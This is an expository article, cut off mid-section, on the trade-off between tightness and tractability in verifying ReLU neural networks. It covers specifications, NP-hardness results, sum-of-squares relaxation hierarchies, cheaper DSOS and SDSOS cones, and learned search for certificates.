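# Tightness versus tractability in the verification of very large neural networks

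## What it means to verify a learned system

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal verification, the older discipline of proving programs and circuits correct, and it grew as engineers began to consider networks for safety-critical work such as flying aircraft and driving cars. A reviewer can compare an ordinary program's code with what its author meant, but a network has no such code to compare, because a training procedure sets its weights from examples. Verification instead treats the trained network, which is a very large formula, as a mathematical function and proves properties of it.

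ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a much-studied case. An early prototype used 45 small networks, each with five inputs describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that such networks should have. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Infinitely many inputs meet those conditions, so testing them one by one cannot establish the property.

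### Networks, specifications and worst cases

The networks in most of this literature alternate two operations. With input $x$ and $L$ layers,

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_i = \max(0,\; W_i z_{i-1} + b_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,L-1, \qquad f(x) = W_L z_{L-1} + b_L.$$

Each matrix $W_i$ holds weights, each vector $b_i$ holds constants called biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The function $\max(0, t)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no unit switches state, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so $f$ is made up of flat pieces, often an enormous number of them.

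A specification consists of a set $X$ of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as an implication that if $x$ lies in $X$, then $f(x)$ lies in $Y$. Their standard example is robustness. For an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly, $X$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which the right label still has the highest score.

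A proof covers only what its specification covers, which becomes awkward when the property concerns meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on chatbot safety in which a language model turns a sentence and several rewordings of it into vectors. The input set is the smallest box around those vectors, and the verifier must show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A successful proof covers the classifier on that box, but not the language model that made the vectors or any rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

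When the output condition is linear, verification becomes an optimization problem. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, pose it in this form: choose a vector $c$ so that $c^\top f(x)$ measures how close the output comes to breaking the rule, and consider

$$p^* = \max_{x \in X} \; c^\top f(x).$$

The property holds exactly when $p^*$ is at most a threshold $d$. A condition made of several linear inequalities requires one such problem for each inequality. For robustness, $c^\top f(x)$ is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct label, and the threshold is zero.

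A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le x_2 \le 1.$$

Its true maximum is 2. Each term is a convex function, meaning that its value at an average of two points never exceeds the average of its values there, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners, so the function's value at any point is no greater than its largest value at a corner. The function equals 2 at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and 0 at the other two corners. A negative weight on either unit in the output can destroy the convexity that makes checking only the corners sufficient. Even for a convex network, the number of corners doubles with every added input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs,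 which gives $2^{3072}$ corners.

### Bounds, and what "unknown" means

Most verifiers compute an upper bound $u$ on $p^*$ rather than $p^*$ itself, and if $u \le d$ the property holds. If the procedure that produces $u$ can be trusted never to undershoot $p^*$, then $u$ is a certificate, which is a checkable object that establishes a bound or a property. Verifiers usually obtain one through a relaxation, which replaces the exact ReLU equations with weaker constraints that every real run of the network still satisfies. The relaxed problem also allows some behaviour the network cannot produce, so its maximum is at least $p^*$. The difference $u - p^*$ is called the gap, and a bound with a small gap is called tight.

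A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) calls sound and complete methods "exact" and sound but incomplete methods "relaxed". When a relaxed verifier fails to prove a property, it can be hard to tell whether the property is false or the verifier was unable to prove a true one.

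Suppose a relaxed verifier proves that the output of the small network above never exceeds 3.5. (Relaxations of different strength give different bounds, none below 2.) One user wants to know whether the output stays at or below 2.5, which is true. Another asks about 1.5, which is false. Both get the same inconclusive answer, because 3.5 is above both thresholds. From this bound, neither user can tell whether the network is unsafe, as in the second case, or safe but the method is too weak to prove it, as in the first.

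Running the network can resolve the uncertainty only by refuting a claim. The value of $f$ at any input is a lower bound on $p^*$, and $f(1,1) = 2$, which refutes the claim about 1.5. The claim about 2.5 has no counterexample, so the first user needs a tighter upper bound to prove it.

Completeness removes the ambiguity only if the verifier has enough time to finish. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen built from six image classifiers, trained with methods meant to make them provably robust. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, ran on 60,000 robustness queries about these classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, which for practical purposes leaves those "unknown" as well.

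### Testing, and proofs about a single run

People mostly test large models instead of verifying them. Researchers search for an input that makes the network fail, often with an attack that follows the network's gradients, and gain confidence when they find none. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer "the model is robust" from "the attack failed", since a heuristic search covers only some inputs and the claim concerns all of them. The problem also arises in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants counterexamples in networks to catch verifiers that claim to have proved false properties, and the version in the 2026 competition hides some of them where standard gradient attacks have trouble finding them.

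SobolBox, one of the entrants that year, is a borderline case. It samples inputs, runs a local search from the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it has found violates it. Its author, Sarthak Das, describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. The scoring shows how much the field cares about the difference between high confidence and proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

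"Verification" can also mean proving that a particular model produced a particular output. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model may want evidence that the company ran the model it advertised. *Sable* (2026) gives the statement to be proved as $y = F(W, x, r)$, meaning that the committed weights $W$ produce the output $y$ on the prompt $x$ with the random seed $r$. Cryptographic proofs of this kind exist for quite large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run of the network) of a language model with 13 billion parameters. But each proof covers only one input, and it shows that the model gave the answer even if that answer is dangerous.

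Proofs typically describe the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a guarantee for the theoretical network can fail for the deployed one, and gives an example in which the deployment's numerical environment makes the network swap its classes. The competition had a milder version of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it satisfies the original constraints exactly in a fixed software environment. The organizers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on rounding.

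### How hard the exact problem is

Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. In verification, the question is whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while its output satisfies others. If the output constraints describe bad behaviour, a "yes" can be proved by giving a counterexample, and a "no" means that the property holds. This is why Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call exact robustness coNP-hard. Unless NP equals coNP, which few expect, some true properties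 have no short proof in any format.

The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and one asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Negation is $1 - x$, and the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three literals is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding up all $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when the assignment works. One more device has to keep the inputs from taking values such as one half, and the one in the 2017 paper does not manage it: at $x = 1/2$ it outputs 0, which its own constraint permits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem stays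 NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Once we fix whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programming handles those quickly. Verification is difficult because $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units. The two-unit example has four patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and up to $2^{300}$ patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

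Many of those patterns may never occur, though, and most cannot when the network has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and $n$ such boundaries cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most about $n^d$ regions. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry use this fact in an algorithm that visits every region and solves a linear program in each. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs. The result is therefore consistent with the NP-completeness proof, which uses one input for each logical variable. They obtain a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take minima and maxima of linear functions, but caution that such a network may need exponentially more neurons than a deep one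 to express the same function.

Depth can make verification hard even when a network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the number of regions for $\ell$ layers at up to about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. They prove that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four units in any layer, if depth may grow.

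Froese and colleagues show that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. So if P differs from NP, then for any factor, such as a hundred or a million, every polynomial-time relaxation gives a bound that is too high by more than that factor on some networks.

These theorems all concern the worst case. Their proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, which nobody trains networks to do. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved several properties despite the $2^{300}$ activation patterns, because their search could ignore many of the units. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't determine whether a particular trained model can be verified, however large it is.

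Unless P equals NP, no single method can be sound, tight and fast on every network. Complete verifiers are sound and tight but may take too long to be practical. Relaxations are sound and fast, but their bounds can be loose, while sampling and other estimates are not sound. Another option is to restrict the networks, by choosing or training ones for which a fast bound is tight.

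## Relaxation hierarchies and what their levels cost

When a relaxation's bound is too loose to prove a property, one remedy is to use a tighter relaxation. A relaxation hierarchy is a numbered sequence of relaxations in which each level is at least as tight as the last and takes more computation to solve. The best-understood hierarchy is for polynomial optimization, where mathematicians have worked out how fast the bounds improve and how fast the computation grows. It applies to ReLU networks because $z = \max(0,t)$ holds exactly when $z \ge 0$, $z \ge t$ and $z(z-t) = 0$. Verifying a ReLU network is therefore a polynomial optimization problem with a variable for every unit.

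### Proofs by squares

A polynomial $p$ never falls below a number $\gamma$ if $p - \gamma$ is never negative, and the largest such $\gamma$ is the minimum of $p$. (An upper bound $u$ on a maximum works the same way, with $u - p$.) So anyone who could always recognize a nonnegative polynomial could also find exact minima. Ahmadi (2013), in *Sum of Squares (SOS) Techniques*, gives a short argument that this is too much to hope for. Take whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and ask whether some division into two groups gives equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. The polynomial

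$$\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^2 - 1)^2 + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n a_i x_i\Big)^2$$

reaches zero only where every $x_i$ is 1 or −1 and the signed numbers cancel, so it has a zero only if an equal division exists. Deciding whether this polynomial of degree four is positive everywhere would settle the question about the numbers.

A more modest goal is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials. Squares are never negative, so such a formula is a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, use the example

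$$4x^4 + 12x^2y^2 + 9y^4 + 1 = (2x^2 + 3y^2)^2 + 1,$$

which shows that the polynomial is never below 1.

Finding the squares is a search over matrices. Let $z$ be a list of monomials, which are products of variables such as $x^2$ or $xy$, and look for a symmetric matrix $Q$ with $p = z^\top Q z$. Mathematicians call $Q$ a Gram matrix. For the example, the list $z = (1, x^2, y^2)$ is enough, with

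$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 6 \\ 0 & 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A symmetric matrix $Q$ is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently if $v^\top Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Any such matrix factors as $Q = VV^\top$, so $p$ is the squared length of the vector $V^\top z$, which is a sum of squares. Conversely, every sum of squares yields a positive semidefinite $Q$.

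A polynomial usually has many Gram matrices, because different products give the same monomial. If we add $xy$ to the list, the term $12x^2y^2$ can come from $x^2$ times $y^2$, from $xy$ times itself, or from both. The Gram matrices of $p$ are the matrices that satisfy one linear equation for each coefficient of $p$. Finding one that is positive semidefinite is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that algorithms can solve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

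Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, however. As Laurent and Slot (2024), in *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies*, explain, Hilbert showed that the two notions always agree only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree two, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. Motzkin published the first explicit exception in 1967:

$$M(x,y) = x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1.$$

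It is nonnegative because the average of $x^4y^2$, $x^2y^4$ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is $x^2y^2$.

$M$ is not a sum of squares. If it were, the polynomials inside the squares would have degree at most three. None could contain $x^3$, because the sum would then contain a positive multiple of $x^6$, and $M$ has no such term. The missing $x^4$ term then rules out $x^2$ in the same way, and the missing $x^2$ term rules out $x$. The same argument rules out powers of $y$. That leaves 1, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, and the only product of two of these that gives $x^2y^2$ is $xy$ times itself. The coefficient of $x^2y^2$ would therefore be a sum of squared numbers, but in $M$ it is −3.

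This argument never uses the constant term, so $M + 1000$ is not a sum of squares either. The true minimum of $M$ is 0, at $x = y = 1$, yet the search for squares returns no finite lower bound at all. Multiplying by $x^2 + y^2 + 1$ changes that:

$$\begin{aligned}(x^2+y^2+1)\,M ={}& (x^2y - y)^2 + (xy^2 - x)^2 + (x^2y^2 - 1)^2 \\ &+ \tfrac14 (xy^3 - x^3y)^2 + \tfrac34 (xy^3 + x^3y - 2xy)^2.\end{aligned}$$

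The multiplier is always positive, so the identity proves that $M$ is nonnegative. However, the proof uses a polynomial of degree eight instead of six and a longer list of monomials. Artin's theorem guarantees that every nonnegative polynomial has a multiplier that works, but the required degree may be very high.

### Raising the level

The hierarchy that Parrilo and Lasserre developed independently also handles constraints. Suppose that the inequalities $g_1(x) \ge 0, \dots, g_m(x) \ge 0$ define the input set $X$. An upper bound $u$ on $p$ over $X$ follows from an identity

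$$u - p = s_0 + s_1 g_1 + \dots + s_m g_m,$$

in which every $s_j$ is a sum of squares, because no term on the right can be negative inside $X$. Level $d$ allows terms of degree up to $2d$, and an SDP finds the smallest $u$ that has such an identity. Raising $d$ only adds possible proofs, so the bound never gets worse. Putinar proved that, under a mild condition on how the inequalities describe a bounded set, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set has a proof of this kind at some level. The bounds therefore converge to the true maximum.

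A triangle is enough to see two levels at work. In the maximum cut problem, one divides the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Label each vertex $x_i = 1$ or $x_i = -1$ according to its group, so that an edge between $i$ and $j$ contributes $\tfrac12(1 - x_ix_j)$. For a triangle, the size of the cut is $(3 - s)/2$ with $s = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, and the true maximum is 2. The best proof at level one uses

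$$(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2 = 3 + 2s,$$

which holds because each $x_i^2$ is 1. It shows that $s \ge -3/2$, so the cut is at most 2.25. Level two permits products of variables inside the squares, and

$$(1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)^2 = 4(1 + s)$$

gives $s \ge -1$. The bound on the cut is then exactly 2.

The same hierarchy has a second form, which shows what each level relaxes. Instead of a point $x$, the solver chooses a number for each monomial of degree up to $2d$ to represent that monomial's average, or moment, under some probability distribution on $X$. The moments of an actual distribution form a positive semidefinite matrix, with a row and a column for each monomial of degree up to $d$, because the average of a square cannot be negative. The relaxation keeps this condition and similar ones for the constraints, but drops the requirement that the numbers come from a distribution.

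In the triangle, level one allows each product $x_ix_j$ to average −1/2, since the matrix with 1 on its diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere is positive semidefinite. No distribution has those averages, because they add up to −3/2 and $s$ is never below −1 when three vertices are split into two groups, as at least two must share a group.

### The price of a level

For $n$ variables at level $d$, the matrix has one row for each monomial of degree up to $d$, so its side is

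$$\binom{n+d}{d}.$$

Its number of distinct entries grows roughly as the square of that.

| Variables | Level | Side of the matrix | Distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 13 million |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | 16 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | $10^{23}$ |

With a million variables, just storing the matrix takes 4 terabytes at eight bytes per entry, even at level one. A million is also small compared with the hundreds of billions of parameters in a frontier-scale model, although each variable here represents a unit rather than a parameter.

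Solving the program takes far more memory and time than storing the matrix. Standard solvers repeatedly solve a linear system with one equation for each coefficient of the polynomial. A polynomial of degree four in 100 variables has 4.6 million coefficients, and a dense system of that size has about $10^{13}$ distinct entries. At level two, the number of coefficients grows as $n^4$, and the time to solve a dense system grows as the cube of its size, so the solving time grows as $n^{12}$.

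Measured times come close to that estimate. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (Ahmadi and Majumdar, 2017) reports times for minimizing random polynomials of degree four on a sphere. The sum-of-squares program took 82 seconds with 20 variables and 1,069 seconds with 25, a growth rate of about $n^{11.5}$. The machine had 16 gigabytes of memory and could not go beyond 25 variables. With enough memory, 50 variables would take over a month at that rate, and a computer a million times faster could handle only about three times as many variables in the same time.

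Convergence theorems bound the level that might be needed. For homogeneous polynomials (all terms have the same degree) on a sphere in $n$ variables, *The sum-of-squares hierarchy on the sphere, and applications in quantum information theory* (2019) proves that the relative error is at most a constant times $(n/\ell)^2$, where $\ell$ is the degree of the sum of squares. This bound holds only when $\ell$ is at least another constant times $n$. If that second constant were one, a problem with 100 variables would need degree 100 before the theorem applied, and the matrix would have more than $10^{40}$ rows.

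The hierarchy converges faster in special cases. *Exponential convergence of sum-of-squares hierarchies for trigonometric polynomials* (2022) shows that the error can shrink exponentially for sums of sines and cosines if the function has finitely many minimum points and curves strictly upward at each. When every variable is 1 or −1, the hierarchy becomes exact by level $n$. But at that level the matrix has $2^n$ rows, one for each assignment of the variables, so the method has no advantage over trying every assignment.

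Convergence in the limit is therefore little help to someone who can compute only level one or two. Low levels often give much tighter bounds than the theorems guarantee. Ahmadi notes that the first few frequently solve a problem completely, and in the experiments on the sphere the sum-of-squares bound equalled the true minimum every time. Ahmadi and Majumdar confirmed this by finding a point on the sphere where the polynomial equalled the bound. A user can show that a bound is tight in this way after computing it, but cannot use the theorems to predict which problems will have tight bounds.

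### Cheaper cones

Ahmadi and Majumdar proposed making the search easier by restricting it to a smaller set of proofs. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition can be written as linear inequalities, so a linear program can search for a diagonally dominant Gram matrix. This method is called DSOS, for "diagonally dominant sum of squares". The proofs it can find are sums of the squares $m_i^2$ and $(m_i \pm m_j)^2$ with nonnegative coefficients, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are monomials.

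The scaled version, SDSOS, also allows $(a m_i + b m_j)^2$ with any weights $a$ and $b$. It requires a second-order cone program, a convex problem that is harder to solve than a linear program but much easier than an SDP. Both methods search a cone, which is a set closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers. Neither can use a square with more than two terms.

The experiments on the sphere show how much this restriction weakens the bounds. Each bound below comes from one random polynomial of the given size, and each time is an average over ten. Higher bounds are better.

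| Variables | Sum-of-squares bound | Time (s) | SDSOS bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.92 | 0.24 | −5.05 | 0.27 |
| 15 | −3.26 | 5.6 | −10.43 | 0.53 |
| 20 | −3.58 | 82 | −17.33 | 1.1 |
| 25 | −3.71 | 1,069 | −25.79 | 8.7 |
| 40 | out of memory | – | −61.25 | 19 |
| 70 | out of memory | – | −176.89 | 295 |

SDSOS reached almost three times as many variables, but its bounds deteriorated quickly. With 25 variables, the sum-of-squares bound was exact, and the SDSOS bound was seven times as far below zero. The DSOS bound was slightly worse, at −26.45. The next level of a hierarchy built on these cones first multiplies the polynomial by $x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$. This improved the SDSOS bound only to −23.14 and took 539 seconds.

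On other problems, the scaled method lost little tightness. A full SDP took 2,503 seconds to bound the price of an option on 50 assets at 18.76. The scaled method gave a bound of 19.42 in 24 seconds, while the unscaled one gave a uselessly loose 252.24. When fitting a convex function to data in 20 variables, the sum-of-squares method could handle only polynomials of degree two, with a total error of 21.28. SDSOS could handle degree four, which reduced the error to 12.94. With fixed computing resources, a weaker method can therefore outperform a stronger one if it can use polynomials of a higher degree.

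Ahmadi and Majumdar also used the method to prove that controllers are stable. In one problem, they sought a region of starting positions from which a six-link pendulum, described by 12 variables, is certain to return to upright. SDSOS took 26 seconds and sums of squares took 1,527. They call the SDSOS region only slightly more conservative, citing a ratio of 0.79. That figure is the twelfth root of the volume ratio, a standard adjustment for dimension, and the SDSOS region has only about 6% of the volume of the sums-of-squares region. But the method also found a balancing controller for a humanoid robot model with 30 state variables in 22.5 minutes, a problem too large for sums of squares on the same machine.

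A very small matrix shows why the cheap cones can lose so much:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x^\top A x = 0.6\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 + 0.4\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2).$$

The formula on the right proves that $A$ is positive semidefinite, and its eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. DSOS cannot prove it, because in each row the diagonal entry is 1 and the others add up to 1.2. For SDSOS to succeed, there would have to be positive numbers $d_1, d_2, d_3$ such that each is at least 0.6 times the sum of the other two. Adding the three inequalities gives

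$$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \ge 1.2\,(d_1 + d_2 + d_3),$$

which is impossible for positive numbers. A different Gram matrix cannot help either, because a polynomial with only degree-two terms has just one. The proof needs a square with three terms, and these cones allow two.

Higher levels do not help with this matrix. A theorem of Ahmadi and Majumdar covers a family that includes $A$ up to a scale factor, and it shows that multiplying by any power of $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$ leaves SDSOS still unable to prove the result. So this hierarchy does not even converge here. (The multipliers do help with some other polynomials: DSOS can prove that a version of Motzkin's polynomial is nonnegative after multiplication by the square of that sum, although plain sums of squares fail on it.)

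The problem gets worse as the number of variables grows. An $n \times n$ matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else is positive semidefinite for every $c$ between 0 and 1, but the same addition of inequalities shows that SDSOS fails once $c$ exceeds $1/(n-1)$. With 1,000 variables, this threshold is just above 0.001, so SDSOS can fail even when all the interactions are weak, if there are many of them and they have the same sign.

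Allowing squares with three terms would prove the result for $A$ immediately, but there are about $n^3/6$ triples of $n$ variables. Ahmadi and Hall instead solve a series of linear programs and use each solution to choose new coordinates for the next, so that squares with two terms in the new coordinates can have many terms in the old ones. Each step gives a bound at least as good as the last without requiring an SDP.

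### Sparsity and symmetry

SDPs can also become much smaller while keeping the full cone, if the problem has the right structure. In the proof about Motzkin's polynomial, comparing coefficients eliminated six of the ten monomials of degree up to three in two variables before any search began. Solvers automate this with the Newton polytope method, a geometric test on the exponents that appear in the polynomial.

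Larger savings come from variables that do not interact. Suppose a polynomial of degree four has 1,000 variables in a chain, and each term involves only two neighbours. The full matrix at level two has 501,501 rows and about $10^{11}$ distinct entries. A sparse version uses a separate matrix for each of the 999 neighbouring pairs. Two variables have six monomials of degree up to two, so each matrix is 6 by 6 and has 21 distinct entries, for a total of 20,979. The sparse version can give a looser bound at the same level, because neighbouring matrices have to match only in the entries that involve just their shared variable.

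The million-fold faster computer would only triple the number of variables. In this example, structure reduces the number of entries by a factor of about six million, and the amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the chain. However, this reduction depends on the groups of variables being small. A fully connected layer links each unit to every unit in the layer before, so the groups are as large as the layers.

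Symmetry helps when exchanging variables leaves the problem unchanged. The proof then stays valid if we average its Gram matrix over all the exchanges, and the averaged matrix has few independent entries. For a quadratic polynomial that treats all $n$ variables alike, the averaged matrix has one value $a$ on the diagonal and one value $b$ elsewhere. It is positive semidefinite exactly when $a - b$ and $a + (n-1)b$ are both nonnegative, which takes two comparisons to check, whatever the size of $n$. The matrix $A$, which lies outside both of the easier-to-check cones, passes this test with values of 0.4 and 2.2.

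### Maximum cut and 3-XOR

Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that, on any graph without negative edge weights, the maximum cut is at least 0.878 times the level-one bound, so the bound is at most about 14% too high.

Their proof turns the solver's answer into an actual cut. A positive semidefinite matrix with 1 on its diagonal describes a set of unit vectors, one for each vertex, whose inner products are the entries of the matrix. An edge whose two vectors are at an angle $\theta$ contributes $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ to the bound. A random plane through the origin divides the vectors into two groups and separates the ends of that edge with probability $\theta/\pi$, which is at least 0.878 times the edge's contribution. The average number of edges cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the bound, and the best cut is at least as large as the average. For the triangle, the vectors are 120 degrees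 apart, each edge is cut with probability two-thirds, and the average cut is 2.

For decades, researchers wondered whether another fast method could improve on this constant. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of approximately satisfying many constraints at once, was known to imply that none could unless P equals NP. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that it comes with a version formalized in the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a range of problems, doing even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes a direct proof that approximating maximum cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard.

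Any fixed level can be solved in polynomial time, so these results imply that, unless P equals NP, no fixed level has a better worst-case guarantee for maximum cut than level one. Higher levels still improve the bound on particular graphs, as level two did on the triangle.

The hierarchy fails badly on a problem called 3-XOR, even though that problem is easy. Each variable is again 1 or −1, and each equation fixes the product of three variables. One small system is

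$$x_1x_2x_3 = 1, \quad x_1x_4x_5 = 1, \quad x_2x_4x_6 = 1, \quad x_3x_5x_6 = -1.$$

Every variable appears in exactly two equations, so multiplying all four equations gives $1 = -1$, and the system has no solution. Multiplying signs is the same as adding bits modulo two, so Gaussian elimination finds such contradictions in any 3-XOR system in about $n^3$ steps.

In a random system of $10n$ equations in $n$ variables, the variables in each equation and the sign on its right-hand side are chosen at random. A given assignment satisfies all the equations with probability $2^{-10n}$, and there are only $2^n$ assignments, so the probability that any of them works is at most $2^{-9n}$. Yet Grigoriev proved in 2001, and Schoenebeck independently in 2008, that the hierarchy typically cannot rule out a solution to such a system until its level is proportional to $n$. Below that level, its upper bound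 on the number of equations that can hold at once is the total number of equations. With enough equations per variable, the true maximum is close to half of them, which is what random guessing achieves.

The proof constructs a set of false moments that passes every test at low levels. It multiplies the given equations together and keeps only the resulting equations that involve few variables. If one of these fixes the value of a monomial, the proof uses that value as the monomial's average. It gives every other monomial an average of zero. In a random system, different equations share few variables, so products of several equations tend to involve many. Any chain of multiplications that ends in $1 = -1$ must pass through equations with a number of variables proportional to $n$. Low levels leave out those equations, so the false moments are consistent with one another at those levels.

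In Gaussian elimination, an equation in 500 variables takes up one row of the table, just as an equation in three does, whereas the hierarchy reaches monomials in 500 variables only at levels with astronomically large matrices. The finished proof is also short, a list of at most $n + 1$ equations to multiply together, and anyone can check it by counting how often each variable appears. But elimination depends heavily on the exact form of the problem. If a few signs change in a system that has a solution, elimination can show that the equations no longer all hold together, but not how many of them still can.

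A failed level therefore shows only that this kind of proof does not work at this size. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists another result titled "Exponential semidefinite complexity of perfect matching", though ordinary algorithms find perfect matchings quickly too. When a semidefinite relaxation of a neural network returns "unknown", the network may still have structure that would give a short proof in another form, and researchers who build proofs from interpretability hope that it does.

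### Learned search for certificates

Since a certificate is easier to check than to find, an unreliable method can be used to search for one. Pelleriti and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read a polynomial and predict a short list of monomials that is sufficient for a sum-of-squares proof. A simple procedure first adds monomials if the list cannot produce all the polynomial's terms. An SDP solver then looks for a Gram matrix on that list. If it finds none, the method lengthens the list and tries again, until it succeeds or has included every monomial that could matter. A bad prediction slows the search but does not cause the method to accept a false proof.

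The learned method can save a great deal of time. On problems with eight variables and degree 20, where the full list has 43,758 monomials, it took an average of 1.46 seconds, while the fastest of three existing solvers took about 2,675 seconds. With 100 variables and degree 10, where the full list has 97 million monomials, it took 18.3 seconds, and all three existing solvers ran out of time or memory.

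A numerical solver's answer is still not quite a proof. In the Gram matrix of the first example above, the solver might return 6.0001 instead of 6, and the matrix would then have a negative eigenvalue and represent a slightly different polynomial. To get a strict certificate that can be checked without trusting the transformer or the solver, one rounds the entries to fractions that reproduce the polynomial's coefficients exactly, then uses exact arithmetic to confirm that no eigenvalue is negative.

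The speedups were measured on polynomials that were certain to have short proofs. Pelleriti and colleagues built their training examples by choosing a short list of monomials and a positive semidefinite matrix and multiplying them out, and they tested on synthetic polynomials too because real benchmarks are scarce. The transformer's first guess was sufficient 85 to 95% of the time on sparse polynomials and those with separate blocks of monomials, but it could fail every time on the most complex dense ones, which then needed the repair steps.

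## Relaxations of neural networks, from intervals to semidefinite programs

Beyond its first level, the general hierarchy takes too much computation for all but tiny networks, so researchers have designed relaxations specifically for the ReLU. The least demanding of these run on networks with millions of units. The tightest is a convex program that is exact but, as far as anyone knows, impossible to solve efficiently.

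The two-unit example shows how they differ. Write $t_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $t_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the numbers that enter the two units, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the numbers that leave them. Since $\max(0,t) = \tfrac12(t + |t|)$ and $t_1 + t_2 = 2x_1$,

$$f = z_1 + z_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(|t_1| + |t_2|\big).$$

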